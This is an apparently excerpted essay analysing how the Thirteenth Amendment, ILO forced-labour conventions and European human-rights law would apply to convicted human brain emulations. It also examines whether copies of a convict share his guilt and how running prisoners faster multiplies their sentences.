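Federal appeals courts have since left prisoners few legal grounds to object to work. In *Vanskike v. Peters* (1992), an Illinois prisoner who had worked as a janitor and in a prison knitting shop sued for the minimum wage. The Seventh Circuit ruled against him, reasoning that the exception in the Thirteenth Amendment suggested that his work was involuntary servitude rather than employment.

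Some courts hold that the Amendment does not protect prisoners at all. Kamal Ghali's *No Slavery Except as a Punishment for Crime* (2008) questions those rulings by pointing to sexual slavery in American prisons. If a conviction removed all protection, a man whom other inmates held as a sexual slave would have no Thirteenth Amendment claim, even though no judge had sentenced him to that and no legislature had authorised it. This seems a decisive objection to the most extreme version of the prevailing reading. An emulated prisoner could use the same argument against a guard who secretly ran him at night to work for a private business.

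### "Duly convicted"

A state can't rely on the exception before trial. Finbar McGarry, who was awaiting trial in a Vermont jail, alleged that officers made him work in the laundry for up to fourteen hours a day at twenty-five cents an hour, and threatened to lock him in a cell for twenty-three hours a day if he refused. In *McGarry v. Pallito* (2012) the Second Circuit let his suit go ahead. Vermont argued that the work was rehabilitative, but the court held that a state may not rehabilitate someone it has not convicted. Jailers may still require detainees to do personal chores, such as cleaning their own cells.

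Requiring an emulation awaiting trial to earn the money for her electricity would stretch *McGarry* too far. She makes no laundry, so her jailer might argue that paying for electricity is her equivalent of cleaning a cell. But earning money for a jailer is a job, not a small personal task like tidying up after oneself.

The conviction must also come from a proper court. An 1892 law let officials sentence Chinese immigrants to up to a year's hard labour, without a jury, for being in the country unlawfully. The Supreme Court held this unconstitutional in *Wong Wing v. United States* (1896). A regulator that found an emulation in breach of its software licence could not sentence it to work either. American courts accept a guilty plea only if the defendant makes it voluntarily, so a plea should be invalid if prosecutors got it by restarting an emulation from a saved state until it agreed. It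 is a separate question whether a conviction extends to copies of the defendant. Jefferson's draft had words about personal guilt that would have helped answer it, but they were dropped.

Courts have disagreed about whether the sentence itself has to mention labour. The phrase "as a punishment" and Kasson's argument in Congress both suggest that it should. In *Watson v. Graves* (1990) the Fifth Circuit said that a prisoner whose sentence did not include hard labour kept his Thirteenth Amendment rights. In *Ali v. Johnson* (2001) the same court held that a prison may require work from anyone sentenced to imprisonment, and it treated the statement in *Watson* as a departure from older precedent. The rule in *Ali* is convenient for prisons, but it lets an administrator decide whether to impose servitude after the judge has fixed the punishment.

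### The Eighth Amendment

A convict without a Thirteenth Amendment claim can still rely on the Eighth Amendment, which forbids "cruel and unusual punishments". It limits how harsh the work and the prison can be, but it doesn't entitle him to wages or free him from work. In *Weems v. United States* (1910) the Supreme Court overturned a sentence of fifteen years' "hard and painful labor" in chains, which a court in the Philippines had imposed on an official for falsifying records. Appeals courts have since applied the Eighth Amendment to prison work that is beyond an inmate's strength, endangers his life or causes undue pain.

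According to Howe, prison officials break the law if they are deliberately indifferent to conditions that deprive a prisoner of a basic human need, such as food, warmth or exercise, or that put his future health at unreasonable risk. Guards also break it if they use force "maliciously and sadistically", sometimes even when the prisoner isn't seriously injured. The rule on force would help an emulation, which has no biological body to injure but could still suffer pain.

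The other tests are hard to apply to an emulation. It needs no food, though a faithful one would presumably need rest and company. If a prison ran an emulated prisoner faster than a biological brain, he would argue that the extra subjective years made his punishment far heavier than the judge had imposed, and the state would answer that the judge had counted in calendar years. The prison could also reset him every evening to his condition that morning, as Emma's makers did with her. He would never be exhausted, and a court looking for lasting damage to his health might find none, although the resets would have erased every day of his sentence from his memory.

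Howe mainly argues that the original meaning of the Thirteenth Amendment should weaken even these protections. In 1865, he says, ordinary readers knew that slavery involved routine whipping. On one Georgia plantation, an overseer could give fifty lashes. If the public understood the Amendment to permit slavery as a punishment, they also understood it to permit such treatment. Judges who follow original meaning consistently should therefore let states whip convicts and keep them in inhumane conditions. Howe doesn't want this. He offers it as a reason not to treat original meaning as conclusive, and notes that even Justice Antonin Scalia, a prominent supporter of the method, said he would not vote to uphold whipping.

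A simpler way to avoid the result is to read the exception as limiting only the Thirteenth Amendment's own ban. A punishment that one amendment permits can still violate another, so a state with a valid conviction must still comply with the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Courts in practice apply that ban to convicts, and an emulation's lawyer could expect them to continue. Howe's argument is a warning about what could follow if a court read the word "slavery" in the exception literally.

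### A convicted emulation writes software

Suppose an Ohio court convicts an emulated accountant of fraud and sentences him to five years in prison. The judge says nothing about work. The prison runs him at ordinary human speed and orders him to write software for outside firms, which pay market rates into the state budget. If he refuses, the prison cuts off his calls to his family. The following discussion is an argument that assumes the Amendment protects emulations.

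He would almost certainly lose on the prevailing reading. He has a valid conviction, and if the court followed *Ali*, a prison sentence would be enough to justify the order to work. The state could keep the money, because the Constitution gives convicts no right to wages. Human prisoners are already in much the same position. Goodwin (2019) reports in *The Thirteenth Amendment* that Alabama paid nothing for ordinary prison jobs and 25 to 75 cents an hour for making goods such as couches and barbecue grills. The Eighth Amendment would probably not help him either, since working ordinary office hours at a keyboard is not cruel. He might have a better case under Ohio law if Ohio removed the exception from its constitution, as several other states have.

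On Pope's reading, the court would have to ask why the prison is making him work, and the evidence suggests the motive is money. His sentence doesn't mention labour, his tasks depend on what customers will buy, and the state would presumably stop making him work if they stopped paying. Officials at a human prison can argue that somebody has to cook the meals and wash the sheets. An emulated prisoner uses neither, so nearly all the useful work he can do is for people outside, which would make the state's motive easier for a court to see.

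The state might answer that his earnings pay for the servers he runs on. A judge could find that reasonable if the state took only enough to cover the actual cost, and suspicious if it took more. But recovering costs is still a financial aim, not a punishment, so this answer also fails on a strict version of Pope's reading.

The legislature could respond by making hard labour part of every sentence for fraud and describing programming as discipline. The accountant would then have to prove that the stated purpose was a pretext. The main practical weakness of Pope's reading is that it protects prisoners only if judges are willing to reject a legislature's stated purpose, which they don't often do.

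Republicans of 1867 would also have cared who gave the orders. If prison staff dealt with the customers and delivered finished code, the accountant would be serving "the officers" of the law, in the words of the House bill. If a firm's managers could log in and direct him, he would have a private master, which would put him closer to Rivers's position in *Reynolds*. A court that followed the prevailing reading could treat the two arrangements alike, as long as the state remained his jailer.

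## What does international law require of prison labour?

Article 2(2)(c) of the ILO's Convention No. 29 exempts a convict's labour from the ban on forced labour only if a court of law convicted him, a public authority supervises and controls the work, and the state does not hire him to private parties or place him at their disposal. Work that fails any of these conditions counts as forced labour unless he truly volunteered for it. In a country that has ratified the Convention, the emulated accountant's case could therefore depend on whether prison staff or a software firm's managers give him his orders, though an American court might not care. Article 25 obliges the state to make illegal forced labour a crime.

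The ILO's *Eradication of forced labour* (2007), a survey of law and practice around the world, sets out how the Committee of Experts interprets these conditions. The Committee is a panel of jurists that checks how countries apply ILO conventions. Its interpretations aren't binding, because the ILO's constitution leaves final decisions on interpretation to the International Court of Justice. But the Committee criticises governments by name, and it counted more than a hundred cases since 1979 in which governments had brought their law or practice closer to the forced-labour conventions.

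### A conviction by a court

A prison may not make people work while they await trial, except to keep the place clean, but it may give them work if they ask for it. Police and administrative officials can't impose labour at all. The Committee interprets "court of law" as requiring a fair trial, with an impartial court, a presumption of innocence, a proper defence, and a clearly defined offence that existed when the accused acted. Nicaragua repealed a decree that let the police impose sentences of compulsory labour. The Committee also objected to a law in Paraguay that made work compulsory for people held under "security measures" as well as for convicts.

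The Paraguayan case is especially relevant to emulations. Suppose a regulator seizes an emulation that has broken out of its host and keeps it on an isolated machine as a security risk. The regulator may have good reasons to hold the emulation, but it can't make it work, because no court has convicted it. Legislatures would also have to write new offences for emulations, such as unlicensed copying, and they could not impose labour for copying done before the law existed.

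### Keeping convicts out of private hands

States had long been selling convicts' labour when the delegates met in 1930. An ILO memorandum of 1932 described three ways they did this. Under the lease system, a contractor housed, fed and guarded the prisoners, paid the state a fee for each one, and put them to work. Under the general contract system, the state kept the buildings and the guards but sold the labour of the whole prison to one contractor for a lump sum. Under the special contract system, the state ran the prison but let contractors' agents direct groups of prisoners inside it, and the contractors paid for the work by the day or by the piece.

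The Committee uses this memorandum to explain what "hired to" meant. The delegates rejected an amendment that would have let private firms use convicts on public works, so a worthy purpose does not justify hiring convicts out to private firms. At the request of the workers' representatives, the delegates also added "placed at the disposal of" to strengthen the clause.

On this reading, the Committee has found fault with prison systems in Germany, Australia and the United Kingdom. Germany made prisoners work, without their consent, in workshops that private firms ran inside state prisons. The prisoners remained under the authority of the prison administration, but the Committee held that Germany was still hiring them out, under what was in effect the old special contract system. The Committee compared privately run prisons in Australia and the United Kingdom to the lease system. The main difference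 was that the state now paid the contractor, whereas under the lease system the contractor had paid the state, and the Committee thought this made no difference to the prisoner. Nor was it persuaded by the argument that an operator had to reinvest any surplus in the prison's industries.

Supervision by a public authority is a separate requirement. A prisoner can't bargain over his conditions as a free worker can, so somebody other than the firm that profits from his work has to set them. In a private prison, the company that uses the labour also exercises much of the authority that is supposed to restrain it. The Committee says occasional inspections of the premises are not enough. It wants supervision to be "effective, systematic and regular", and it regards this as a job for government labour inspectors.

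### When a prisoner agrees to work for a company

Prisoners in many countries work for private firms without putting their governments in breach. Under the Committee's reading of the definition of forced labour, a prisoner's work isn't forced if he really volunteers and isn't threatened with a penalty. The state then doesn't need to rely on the exception or meet its conditions.

Prisoners have poor alternatives to working, so the Committee asks for their written consent but does not treat a signature as proof that they are willing. The penalty for refusing work can be the loss of a privilege, such as a good report that would have shortened the sentence. The Committee considers a prisoner's work most likely to be voluntary when the job resembles a free worker's in its wages, social security and safety. Wages may be somewhat lower, and the prison may deduct the cost of board and lodging under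 strict public control, but health and safety protection must be the same. The Committee also gives some weight to other benefits, such as a skill the prisoner can use after release or the offer of a job outside.

Some governments replied that prison labour is worth less than free labour because other prison programmes interrupt it and firms must keep training new people as others leave. The Committee took note of this argument. It is a fair reason for paying prisoners less, but it doesn't remove the need to ask for their consent.

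### Ottawa came round and Washington did not

Canada and the United States both told the ILO in 2006 that this part of the Convention stood in the way of ratification. Canada complained that the Committee read the exception so narrowly that almost any prison work involving private enterprise would breach the Convention. Canada regarded partnerships with business as an essential part of modern prison policy. The United States said its main obstacle was concern that the Convention could limit private firms' involvement with inmate labour. An American advisory panel had suspended its examination of the Convention in the mid-1980s and had not resumed it.

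Canada's complaint was misdirected. The treaty itself contains the words about private companies, and the Committee's approach to consent gives businesses more leeway than the exception's wording alone would. Canada had a stronger case if it meant that few real prisons could meet the Committee's standard of consent. But at least one Canadian prison seems to have come close. Jordan House, a labour scholar at Brock University, describes how prisoners at a privately managed abattoir in Guelph, Ontario, formed a union in 1977 and won full rights as workers. The union lasted nearly two decades.

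Canada eventually changed its mind and ratified the convention on 13 June 2011, with effect a year later, according to the United Nations' record, *Convention (No. 29) Concerning Forced or Compulsory Labour*. It joined the 2014 protocol in 2019, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada commits to combating labour exploitation and promoting safer workplaces* (2019). NUPGE, a Canadian public-sector union, recalls that the government had at one point worried about a privately run prison in Penetanguishene, Ontario. The province took that prison back when the contract ended in November 2006, before Canada ratified the convention.

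Ratification did not make Canadian prison work voluntary. The government had told the ILO that prisoners apply for work in writing and that the whole process rests on consent. But in The Link's *Labour advocates call for unionization of incarcerated workers*, former prisoner Jeff Ewert says many prisons lock inmates in their cells during the working day if they don't work. Pay runs from $5.25 to $6.90 a day. Consent hardly matters when a prisoner works for the state, because the exception covers that work anyway. But work for a private partner requires consent, and being locked in a cell for not working looks very much like a penalty for refusing.

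The United States still has not ratified the convention. It has also been cutting its financial support for the ILO, according to Mind's *ILO welcomes momentum in ratifying conventions*, so ratification does not seem near. A 1998 ILO declaration commits every member to respect the principle of eliminating forced labour, whether or not it has ratified the conventions. An American prisoner could cite the declaration, but its general principle is weak support for a ban on private workshops that other major treaties leave out.

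### Crimes for which a state may not impose labour

Convention No. 105, of 1957, takes some prison labour back out of the exception. It followed an inquiry by the United Nations and the ILO, which found that states commonly used forced labour to coerce their political opponents. Much of this labour came from sentences that courts had imposed under criminal statutes, so it could satisfy every condition in the earlier treaty. The new convention banned forced labour for five purposes:

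- political coercion or education, or punishment for holding or expressing political views
- mobilising labour for economic development
- labour discipline
- punishment for taking part in strikes
- racial, social, national or religious discrimination

Convention No. 105 (1957) can prohibit forced labour even when a court has convicted the worker. It doesn't include the exceptions in the 1930 treaty, so the Committee applies the ban to ordinary prison work as well as to sentences of hard labour. The ban does not protect robbers, kidnappers or people who incite violence. A government also doesn't breach the convention by fining a dissident or by imprisoning him without making him work, although it may well be violating his freedom of speech under another treaty.

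Canada deposited its ratification of this convention in July 1959, according to the Canada Treaty Series' *Convention concerning the abolition of forced labour* (1961). The United States ratified it in 1991, so it has accepted these limits on the exception but not the treaty that contains the exception.

If the convention protects emulations, its bans on forced labour as a means of labour discipline or as punishment for striking could matter most to them. A legislature that made it a crime for emulated workers to strike, or to leave a host before their contract ended, could not punish them with compulsory work. An emulation convicted of publishing a demand for the vote would have the same protection.

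The accountant is a fraudster, and these rules do little to help him. The ban on mobilising labour for economic development should apply if he could show that the state was convicting people to staff its software industry. The Committee does look for prison systems that governments have diverted to economic development. If emulated convicts had to work and biological ones did not, he could also allege discrimination, but he would have to show that running on a computer counts as a "social" ground.

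### What counts as ordinary prison work

Article 4 of the European Convention on Human Rights prohibits forced labour but exempts work done "in the ordinary course of detention". The detention must comply with Article 5, which allows states to detain some people who have not been convicted, so the exemption does not require a conviction. It also does not mention private companies. If the detention is lawful, whether the work is exempt therefore depends on what counts as "ordinary".

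*Van Droogenbroeck v. Belgium* (1982) concerned a repeat offender whom a Belgian court had sentenced to two years for theft and then placed "at the Government's disposal" for ten more. The authorities told him he had to save money from prison work before they would release him. The European Court of Human Rights found that he had lacked a proper court review of his detention, but it rejected his forced-labour complaint because the work was meant to help him return to society and other European countries had similar rules.

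*Stummer v. Austria* (2011) concerned a man who had spent about twenty-eight years in prison, working for much of that time, without earning an old-age pension for those years. He argued that work without pension cover was no longer ordinary by modern standards. The court found too little agreement in European states' practice on pensions for prisoners and ruled against him, though it told Austria to keep the matter under review. The Committee of Experts had meanwhile been criticising Austria because its law required a prisoner's consent to work for a private firm outside the prison, but not in a private workshop inside it.

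The ICCPR's exception for work "normally required" of detainees is much like the European one. The American Convention on Human Rights of 1969 is closer to the ILO's model. According to the ILO survey, it requires public supervision, forbids placing prisoners at the disposal of any private party, and says forced labour must not harm a prisoner's "physical or intellectual capacity". A prison that deleted some of an emulated prisoner's memories to make him more content with his work would probably breach that last rule, at least in a country that had ratified the treaty. The United States has signed it but not ratified it.

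A test based on ordinary practice works poorly for emulations because there is no practice yet. The first few countries to run emulated prisoners would set the standard by which a court might later judge them. If ten European states ran emulated convicts at fifty times human speed, a government lawyer could cite *Stummer* and argue that this was now ordinary practice. The ILO's conditions don't change with state practice, because a company is a private party no matter how many states hire out prisoners to it.

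*Van Droogenbroeck* gives the emulated prisoner one good argument. The court accepted the work partly because it prepared the man for release. An emulated prisoner who was reset every night could never acquire a skill or a habit of work, so the work would not serve that purpose.

### Renting the prison

Suppose the accountant is in Ontario instead of Ohio. Convention No. 29 has been in force there since June 2012. Suppose also that the law protects him as a person and that a court has properly convicted him. The prison service has no data centre, so it rents machines from a cloud company. No prison has ever held an emulation, so what follows is an argument about how the Convention would apply.

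His lawyer would say that the prison has literally placed him at the company's disposal, because the company can stop, copy or wipe him, which is more than any contractor could do under the lease system. The state would answer that the clause is about labour, and that a government that rents a prison building doesn't hand the inmates to the landlord. The Committee itself wrote that the Convention deals with how prison labour is used and leaves the general treatment of prisoners to the state.

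The state's answer seems right, but it covers only a company that hosts the accountant without controlling his work. Suppose the prison service encrypts his files and holds the keys, its officers start and stop him, and he does bookkeeping for the province. The company supplies only electricity and hardware. That arrangement should be lawful, provided the officers are really in charge.

The state's case is weaker if the company's engineers run the emulated prisoner. If they set his hours, choose his speed and restore him after a crash, the company is operating a private prison, even if all his bookkeeping goes to the province. The Committee would probably conclude that he was at the company's disposal, even though the province was paying the company.

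The computing needed to run a human mind would be expensive, so a state might be tempted by a discount. The company hosting the accountant could offer to cut the state's bill in return for a few hours of his time each day, or for the right to train its products on records of how he works. Although the company would pay the state no money, it would still be hiring a convict, because it would be getting his labour in exchange for something of value.

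### Supervising a prisoner who runs fast

To supervise an emulated prisoner, an inspector would need access to the running system and to records of his tasks, hours, speed and complaints that the host could not alter. Walking through the data hall would not show her how he was being treated.

Speed makes this much harder. If the accountant runs at a thousand times human speed, an inspector who visits every thirty days would see him about once every 82 subjective years. To give him the equivalent of a monthly visit, she would have to come every 43 minutes. His eight-hour working day would last less than half a minute for her. If she spent ten minutes reading his complaint, almost a week would pass for him.

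The state could pause him whenever he complained, so that he felt no delay, but his family outside would still be waiting. It could appoint emulated inspectors who run as fast as he does, but then someone would have to make sure the company hosting them could not pressure them. Automatic monitoring would help catch long hours or missed rest, but software alone probably could not be the supervising "authority", because the Committee wants officials who take responsibility for a prisoner's conditions, not just a log of them.

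The obvious solution is to run compelled workers at a speed human officials can follow. Convention No. 29 has no rule about speed, but the state must supervise the work effectively. If it can't do that when workers run at a thousand times human speed, it shouldn't be allowed to rely on the exception at that speed.

### Can he say no to his host?

Suppose the company wants the accountant's labour openly and asks him to sign a contract. In British private prisons, the director works for the contractor and also has custody of the prisoner, so the Committee thought it both essential and "very difficult" to ensure that refusing work did not affect how the prisoner lived. That concern applies especially strongly to the accountant, because his host would control whether he continued to exist.

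That control can't by itself make all the accountant's work forced, just as hosting alone doesn't make an emulation a slave, because free emulations need hosts too. The ILO survey notes that needing to earn a living doesn't by itself make work compulsory, unless the state or the employer is responsible for other pressures on the worker. In a prison, the state is responsible for nearly all such pressures, and here it has put the accountant on that machine and forbidden him to leave.

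An emulated prisoner's consent to work for a company could count only if the state took away the company's power to switch him off. The law would have to guarantee his running time whether or not he worked, and refusing could not affect his speed, memory, calls home or release date. He would need the right to quit after reasonable notice. The prison would have to ask him once and accept his answer, rather than restarting him and asking again until he agreed.

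Wages are also a problem, because the Committee lets prisons deduct board and lodging from them. The accountant's lodging is a large share of a data centre, so a company that charged him the full cost could pay him a high nominal salary and still leave him with nothing, or in debt. The Committee notes in its survey that many countries protect the part of a wage that a worker needs to support himself and his family. For an emulation, that part would have to cover the computing that keeps him running.

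A government can easily avoid these requirements by using the accountant's labour itself instead of hiring him out to a software company. If he writes code for the provincial tax office and prison officers supervise him properly, the exception in Article 2(2)(c) of the Convention covers his work, even if he doesn't consent and isn't paid a minimum wage.

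## If a convicted person is copied, are the copies convicted too?

If the accountant does good work for the tax office, the prison may want copies of him. It holds his file, so it could copy him overnight, even a thousand times if it had the hardware. Every copy would remember the fraud, the trial and the sentencing. The state would argue that each copy is the man the court convicted, so the exception for prison labour covers them all.

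But the court convicted one man, and the exceptions in both the Thirteenth Amendment and Convention No. 29 require a conviction. No court has had to decide whether a conviction also applies to a copy of the convicted person. The people who have thought hardest about this are mostly philosophers who write about split brains and teleporters. Few of them considered the legal question, but the rest of this section applies their arguments to it.

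### Who did it, and whom did the court convict?

With ordinary prisoners, the person convicted is the person who committed the crime, unless the court made a mistake. With copies, the two may not be the same person, depending on when the copy is made and who makes it.

Suppose the accountant commits his fraud in March and copies himself in April, and the police arrest both copies in May. Both remember doing it, so if guilt survives copying, both are guilty. But if prosecutors try only one, the other isn't a "party" whom a court has "duly convicted", even if he is guilty. He has had no chance to defend himself, and he may want to run a different defence.

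Schrader (1997) considered this situation in *Re: Uploading (Who is Who?)*, a message to a mailing list where someone had asked which of the two the police should arrest. He thought a court could try them together, as it does with other co-defendants. One copy might then testify that he knew the other was guilty because they had been the same person at the time of the crime. Schrader expected this to deter criminals from copying themselves. But the witness would also be confessing, so prosecutors would probably have to offer him a deal first.

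Now suppose the accountant copies himself a year into his sentence, by getting a friend to start his file on a server outside the prison. Both copies remember the trial, because it happened before the copying. The case for treating the outside copy as convicted is therefore much stronger than it was for the copy made in April. It would also be strange if a prisoner could create a free and innocent version of himself by smuggling out a file. The outside copy should owe only four more years, since he remembers serving the first.

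Or the prison might make the copy, to get more work done. This copy has the same connection to the fraud and the trial as the one on the outside server. The two differ only in who made them and why, and neither generally matters in theories of personal identity.

Finally, suppose there are a dozen copies and one of them steals from the tax office. He alone did it, so a court may convict only him. The others might have done the same in his place, but courts don't punish people for what they would have done.

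### Does guilt survive copying?

*Does Division Multiply Desert?* (Pummer 2014) describes a man who murders an old lady. A week later, after he has repented, a drunk driver hits him. Surgeons transplant each half of his brain into its own cloned body, and two men, Lefty and Righty, wake up. Either half alone would have been enough for the murderer to survive. But Lefty and Righty are different people, since tickling Lefty makes only Lefty laugh, so they can't both be the same person as the murderer.

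Some philosophers conclude that identity can't branch, so neither man is the murderer. If only the person who committed a crime can deserve punishment for it, neither deserves punishment. This is hard to accept, because Lefty would have been guilty if the other half of the brain had died on the way to hospital. His guilt would depend on whether someone a hundred miles away survived, even though Lefty himself would be the same either way.

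The no-branching view would also let criminals escape punishment by copying themselves. Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, imagines that a man called McCoy kills his enemy Hatfield and then steps into a machine that replaces him with a replica. If the law equates a person with his body, McCoy is dead and the replica, created after the murder, is innocent. Walker adds a jobseeker who bombs a philosophy conference, replicates himself and applies for the vacant posts. Walker uses these stories against the bodily view, but they work equally well against the no-branching view if McCoy makes two replicas. The no-branching view also doesn't help a state that wants more labour, because the copies would be new people whom no court had convicted.

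In the same exchange as Schrader, Sandberg (1997) took the opposite view, that all copies are equally responsible for their shared past and "all should be punished". He recalled a comic story about an amoeba-like alien that split in two to escape punishment, after which both halves claimed to be innocent and under age. He also suggested that copies should divide their possessions fairly. The obvious objection is that a thousand copies would then share one person's possessions but each serve the full sentence.

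There is a good practical reason not to let copies share a sentence as they share a house. If they could, the accountant could make a thousand copies of himself and each would be out in less than two days. Making every copy serve the full term prevents this. But this reason applies only to someone who copies himself, which is the case Sandberg was discussing. When the prison makes the copies, the prisoner isn't using them to shorten his sentence.

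Walker thinks the puzzle comes from using "same person" in two senses. He borrows the philosopher Charles Peirce's distinction between types and tokens. Each printed copy of *Hamlet* is a token, and the play is the type. Walker proposes that a person is also a type, of which each copy is a token, so Lefty and Righty are different tokens of the same person. He argues in *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* (2020) that any theory of identity that rules out branching runs into serious trouble over criminal punishment, and that the distinction between types and tokens avoids it.

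Unlike the text of *Hamlet*, however, people change. Carboncopies, an organisation that works on brain emulation, says in an essay that identical tokens represent different types once they diverge. The accountant's copies would diverge within minutes of starting work, so if guilt belonged to the type, it might lapse just as quickly. Walker treats divergence as a lesser worry because it doesn't settle what the copies are at the instant they wake. That may be enough for metaphysics, but divergence matters more for punishment because a prison sentence lasts for years.

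Walker could loosen the type so that a person can change and still belong to it. But then a backup that the accountant saved before the fraud would also be the same person, and guilty of a crime he had never committed. A prison might prefer that backup, since he would be honest and have no grudge against the state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* recounts that John Locke asked how punishing someone for acts he can't remember would differ from his "being created miserable". That phrase closely fits starting up the backup in a cell, since he would have no memory of the fraud.

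The natural repair is to say that a copy is guilty only if his own past includes the crime. But guilt would then depend only on the copy's history, not on the type. Walker's critics have made related points in the *Omsk Scientific Bulletin*, a Russian journal that published a translation of his 2020 article. Kochnev (2023), in *Punish no clone*, argues that the theory has difficulty with persons and works of art that exist over time. Mertsalov (2023), in *In defence of the standard psychological theory*, argues that the ordinary view of identity as psychological continuity can deal with guilt after branching without types.

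David Lewis, an American philosopher, had a stranger solution, known as multiple occupancy. As Pummer explains it, there were always two people, who shared one body until the accident. Both committed the murder, so both are guilty. This theory is the most convenient one for the prison, because it would mean that all thousand accountants were present at the trial, sharing one body, and that the court convicted every one of them.

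The problem with multiple occupancy is that the number of people at the trial depends on how many copies are made later. If the prison makes five hundred copies next year instead of a thousand, the judge sentenced fewer defendants last year. The judge could not have known how many people he was sending to prison. Walker also considers Lewis's account and rejects it.

A copy whose past includes the crime seems to share the guilt, whichever theory best explains why. Otherwise, a murderer could escape guilt by being copied. But a copy can share the guilt without having a conviction, and neither guilt nor a conviction makes it lawful to create the copy.

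### May the state make more convicts?

Even if a copy deserves five years in prison from the moment he exists, the prison still needs authority to create him. Similarly, the police may arrest anyone who commits a burglary, but they may not arrange burglaries in order to make more arrests. The judge's order gives the prison custody of the accountant for five years but does not give it permission to copy him.

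The state might reply that the convicted person gave up his right not to be copied when he broke the law. The Uehiro Centre's *Lifespan Enhancement and Punishment*, a comment on whether prisons could withhold life-extending treatment, mentions a theory on which criminals forfeit a significant range of rights, but leaves open how far that range extends. It must have limits, or a prison could take a kidney from a biological person convicted of fraud. The copies also have an interest, because the state would be creating each of them for a life that begins in prison.

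A defence lawyer would argue that copying the prisoner adds a punishment that no court imposed, because the copies would together serve five thousand years on a five-year sentence. Pummer calls the principle behind this objection Irrelevance of Division. It holds that the total amount of deserved punishment can't increase merely because a person divides.

Pummer shows that the principle is harder to defend than it looks. If only Lefty survives, Lefty deserves the murderer's punishment, *X*. How much a person deserves shouldn't depend on whether another person exists, so Lefty still deserves *X* if Righty survives as well. By the same reasoning, Righty deserves *X*, so the total is 2*X*. Anyone who wants to avoid the doubling must either deny that wrongdoers deserve punishment or accept that another person's existence can change what Lefty deserves.

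*There’s No Need to Rethink Desert*, a reply to Pummer, accepts the doubling but argues that it does no harm as long as we remember that people always deserve punishment for particular acts. If a murderer who deserves twenty years splits into a million people, each deserves twenty years for that one murder. If the million then merge with a woman who deserves fifteen years for her own crime, the resulting person deserves no more punishment than if the murderer had merged with her without splitting, because there are still only two crimes to punish.

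The state's best defence is therefore that each copy serves only the sentence the offender earned. No copy would spend more than five years in prison, so a judge who considered each prisoner separately would find no sentence disproportionate to the crime. Pummer's argument that dividing is at least as good for a person as ordinary survival strengthens this defence. On the night before the copying, the accountant can still expect five years in prison followed by release.

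The defence works for copies that already exist, but it gives the state no reason to make any. If it were good to create people who deserve punishment, the prison would have as much reason to copy inmates who are too ill to work as those who can. The prison wants to copy the accountant because he is useful, not because he committed fraud.

Each copy would probably also be punished beyond the sentence. When the five years are over, a thousand men would leave prison with claims to the same house, pension and marriage. Under Sandberg's proposal they would divide the property and renegotiate the marriage, so each would lose nearly everything he owned. Ordinary convicts lose homes and marriages too, and courts don't usually count that as part of the punishment. But here the prison would have caused the loss deliberately, for its own benefit, after sentencing.

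The bar on punishing twice raises another difficulty for the state. The Fifth Amendment forbids putting a person in jeopardy twice for the same offence, and Article 14(7) of the ICCPR forbids punishing anyone again for an offence after a final conviction. The state would say that it punishes each copy once. But to make a copy work at all, it has to say that he is the man the court convicted, and that man is already serving his sentence as another copy. If the copy is someone else, no court has convicted him. Walker's theory adds to the state's difficulty, because if the guilty person is the type, he has served his sentence as soon as one token has served it.

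Multiple occupancy would solve this problem for the state, if a court could accept it. Another solution is to drop the assumption that only the person who committed an act can be guilty of it. *Punishing (Not)Innocent Persons?* (Nekhaev 2023) does this using principles from agency law, which deals with people who act on behalf of others. For example, an employer can be liable for what a clerk did. This might explain how a copy can be guilty of the accountant's fraud, but the punishment clause also requires a conviction, which these principles don't provide.

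The copy on the outside server could make the same argument, that the convicted man is still in his cell. But a judge would have strong reason to stop prisoners from escaping by copying themselves, and could treat the copy as an escapee. A court has no such reason to be strict with copies that the prison made. It could still rule that a copy is the convicted man when deciding custody and a separate man when counting punishments. That would be inconsistent, but the drafters of these rules assumed that each defendant has one body, and their wording doesn't clearly forbid it.

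The state could avoid the argument by separately trying and convicting each copy made after the crime. But it would have to make the copies before it had any authority to hold them, and then prosecute people it had created for that purpose. The defence could challenge the prosecution on both grounds.

### Five years at a hundred times speed

The prison can multiply the accountant's sentence both by copying him and by running him faster. The table covers the case where the prison makes the copies on the day he is sentenced, so that there are 1,000 of him in all.

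| Arrangement | Calendar time for each | Subjective time for each | Total subjective time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prisoner at ordinary speed | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| 1,000 copies at ordinary speed | 5 years | 5 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 copies at 100 times speed, sentence measured in subjective time | About 18 days | 5 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 copies at 100 times speed, sentence measured by the calendar | 5 years | 500 years | 500,000 years |

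No judge has to approve the change from five years to 500. A technician can make it by altering a setting.

Proportionality is a much better argument against speeding up a prisoner than against copying one. Each of the thousand copies run at ordinary speed arguably serves a normal sentence for fraud, but someone who lives through 500 years in prison for fraud has plainly been punished much more severely. The Supreme Court overturned a far shorter sentence in *Weems*. The state could still insist that the sentence means calendar years, but five calendar years have always been five years of the prisoner's life too, so nobody has needed to say which the judge meant.

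Subjective time determines how much punishment the prisoner experiences, while calendar time determines how long the public is protected from him. His victims might be angry if he were released after 18 days, even if he had lived through five years and reformed. The safest rule for the prisoner would end his sentence when either measure reached five years. A state that wanted to keep him confined for five calendar years would then have to run him no faster than a biological brain. It would also lose most of its incentive to speed him up, because the faster he worked, the sooner he would be released.

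The best-known version of a speeded-up sentence is meant to punish, not to produce output. In *Enhanced punishment*, the philosopher Rebecca Roache wrote about the mother and stepfather of Daniel Pelka, a four-year-old English boy they had starved, beaten and murdered. She called their life sentences, with a minimum of thirty years, "almost laughably inadequate", and listed technologies that might make such sentences more severe. One was to upload a criminal's mind and run it a million times faster than normal, so that he could serve a thousand years in eight and a half hours. A few more hours would allow several centuries of rehabilitation. She wrote that the "vilest criminals" could do a millennium of hard labour between sunrise and sunset.

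Newspapers reported that Roache had proposed uploading criminals to punish them, but on 26 March 2014 she added a note saying that she does not advocate the methods she described. She had doubted from the start that anyone would resolve the philosophical problems well enough to use uploading as a punishment. Scanning might kill the criminal, or it might only copy him. If it only copied him, a murderer with thirty years left to serve would still be in his cell, while a copy who remembered being him served a thousand years.

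David Wallace replied in a comment that prison could already be made worse without computers. He argued that whips, racks and starvation diets have long been available, and that Britain gave them up on the principle that the state should not inflict that much suffering on anyone. Roache answered that she opposes torture too, but thought the most severe sentences might be made harsher without reaching it, and wanted people to debate where the limit lies. Another commenter, Owen Schaefer, suggested that extending convicts' lives by centuries might benefit them, since most prefer life in prison to death.

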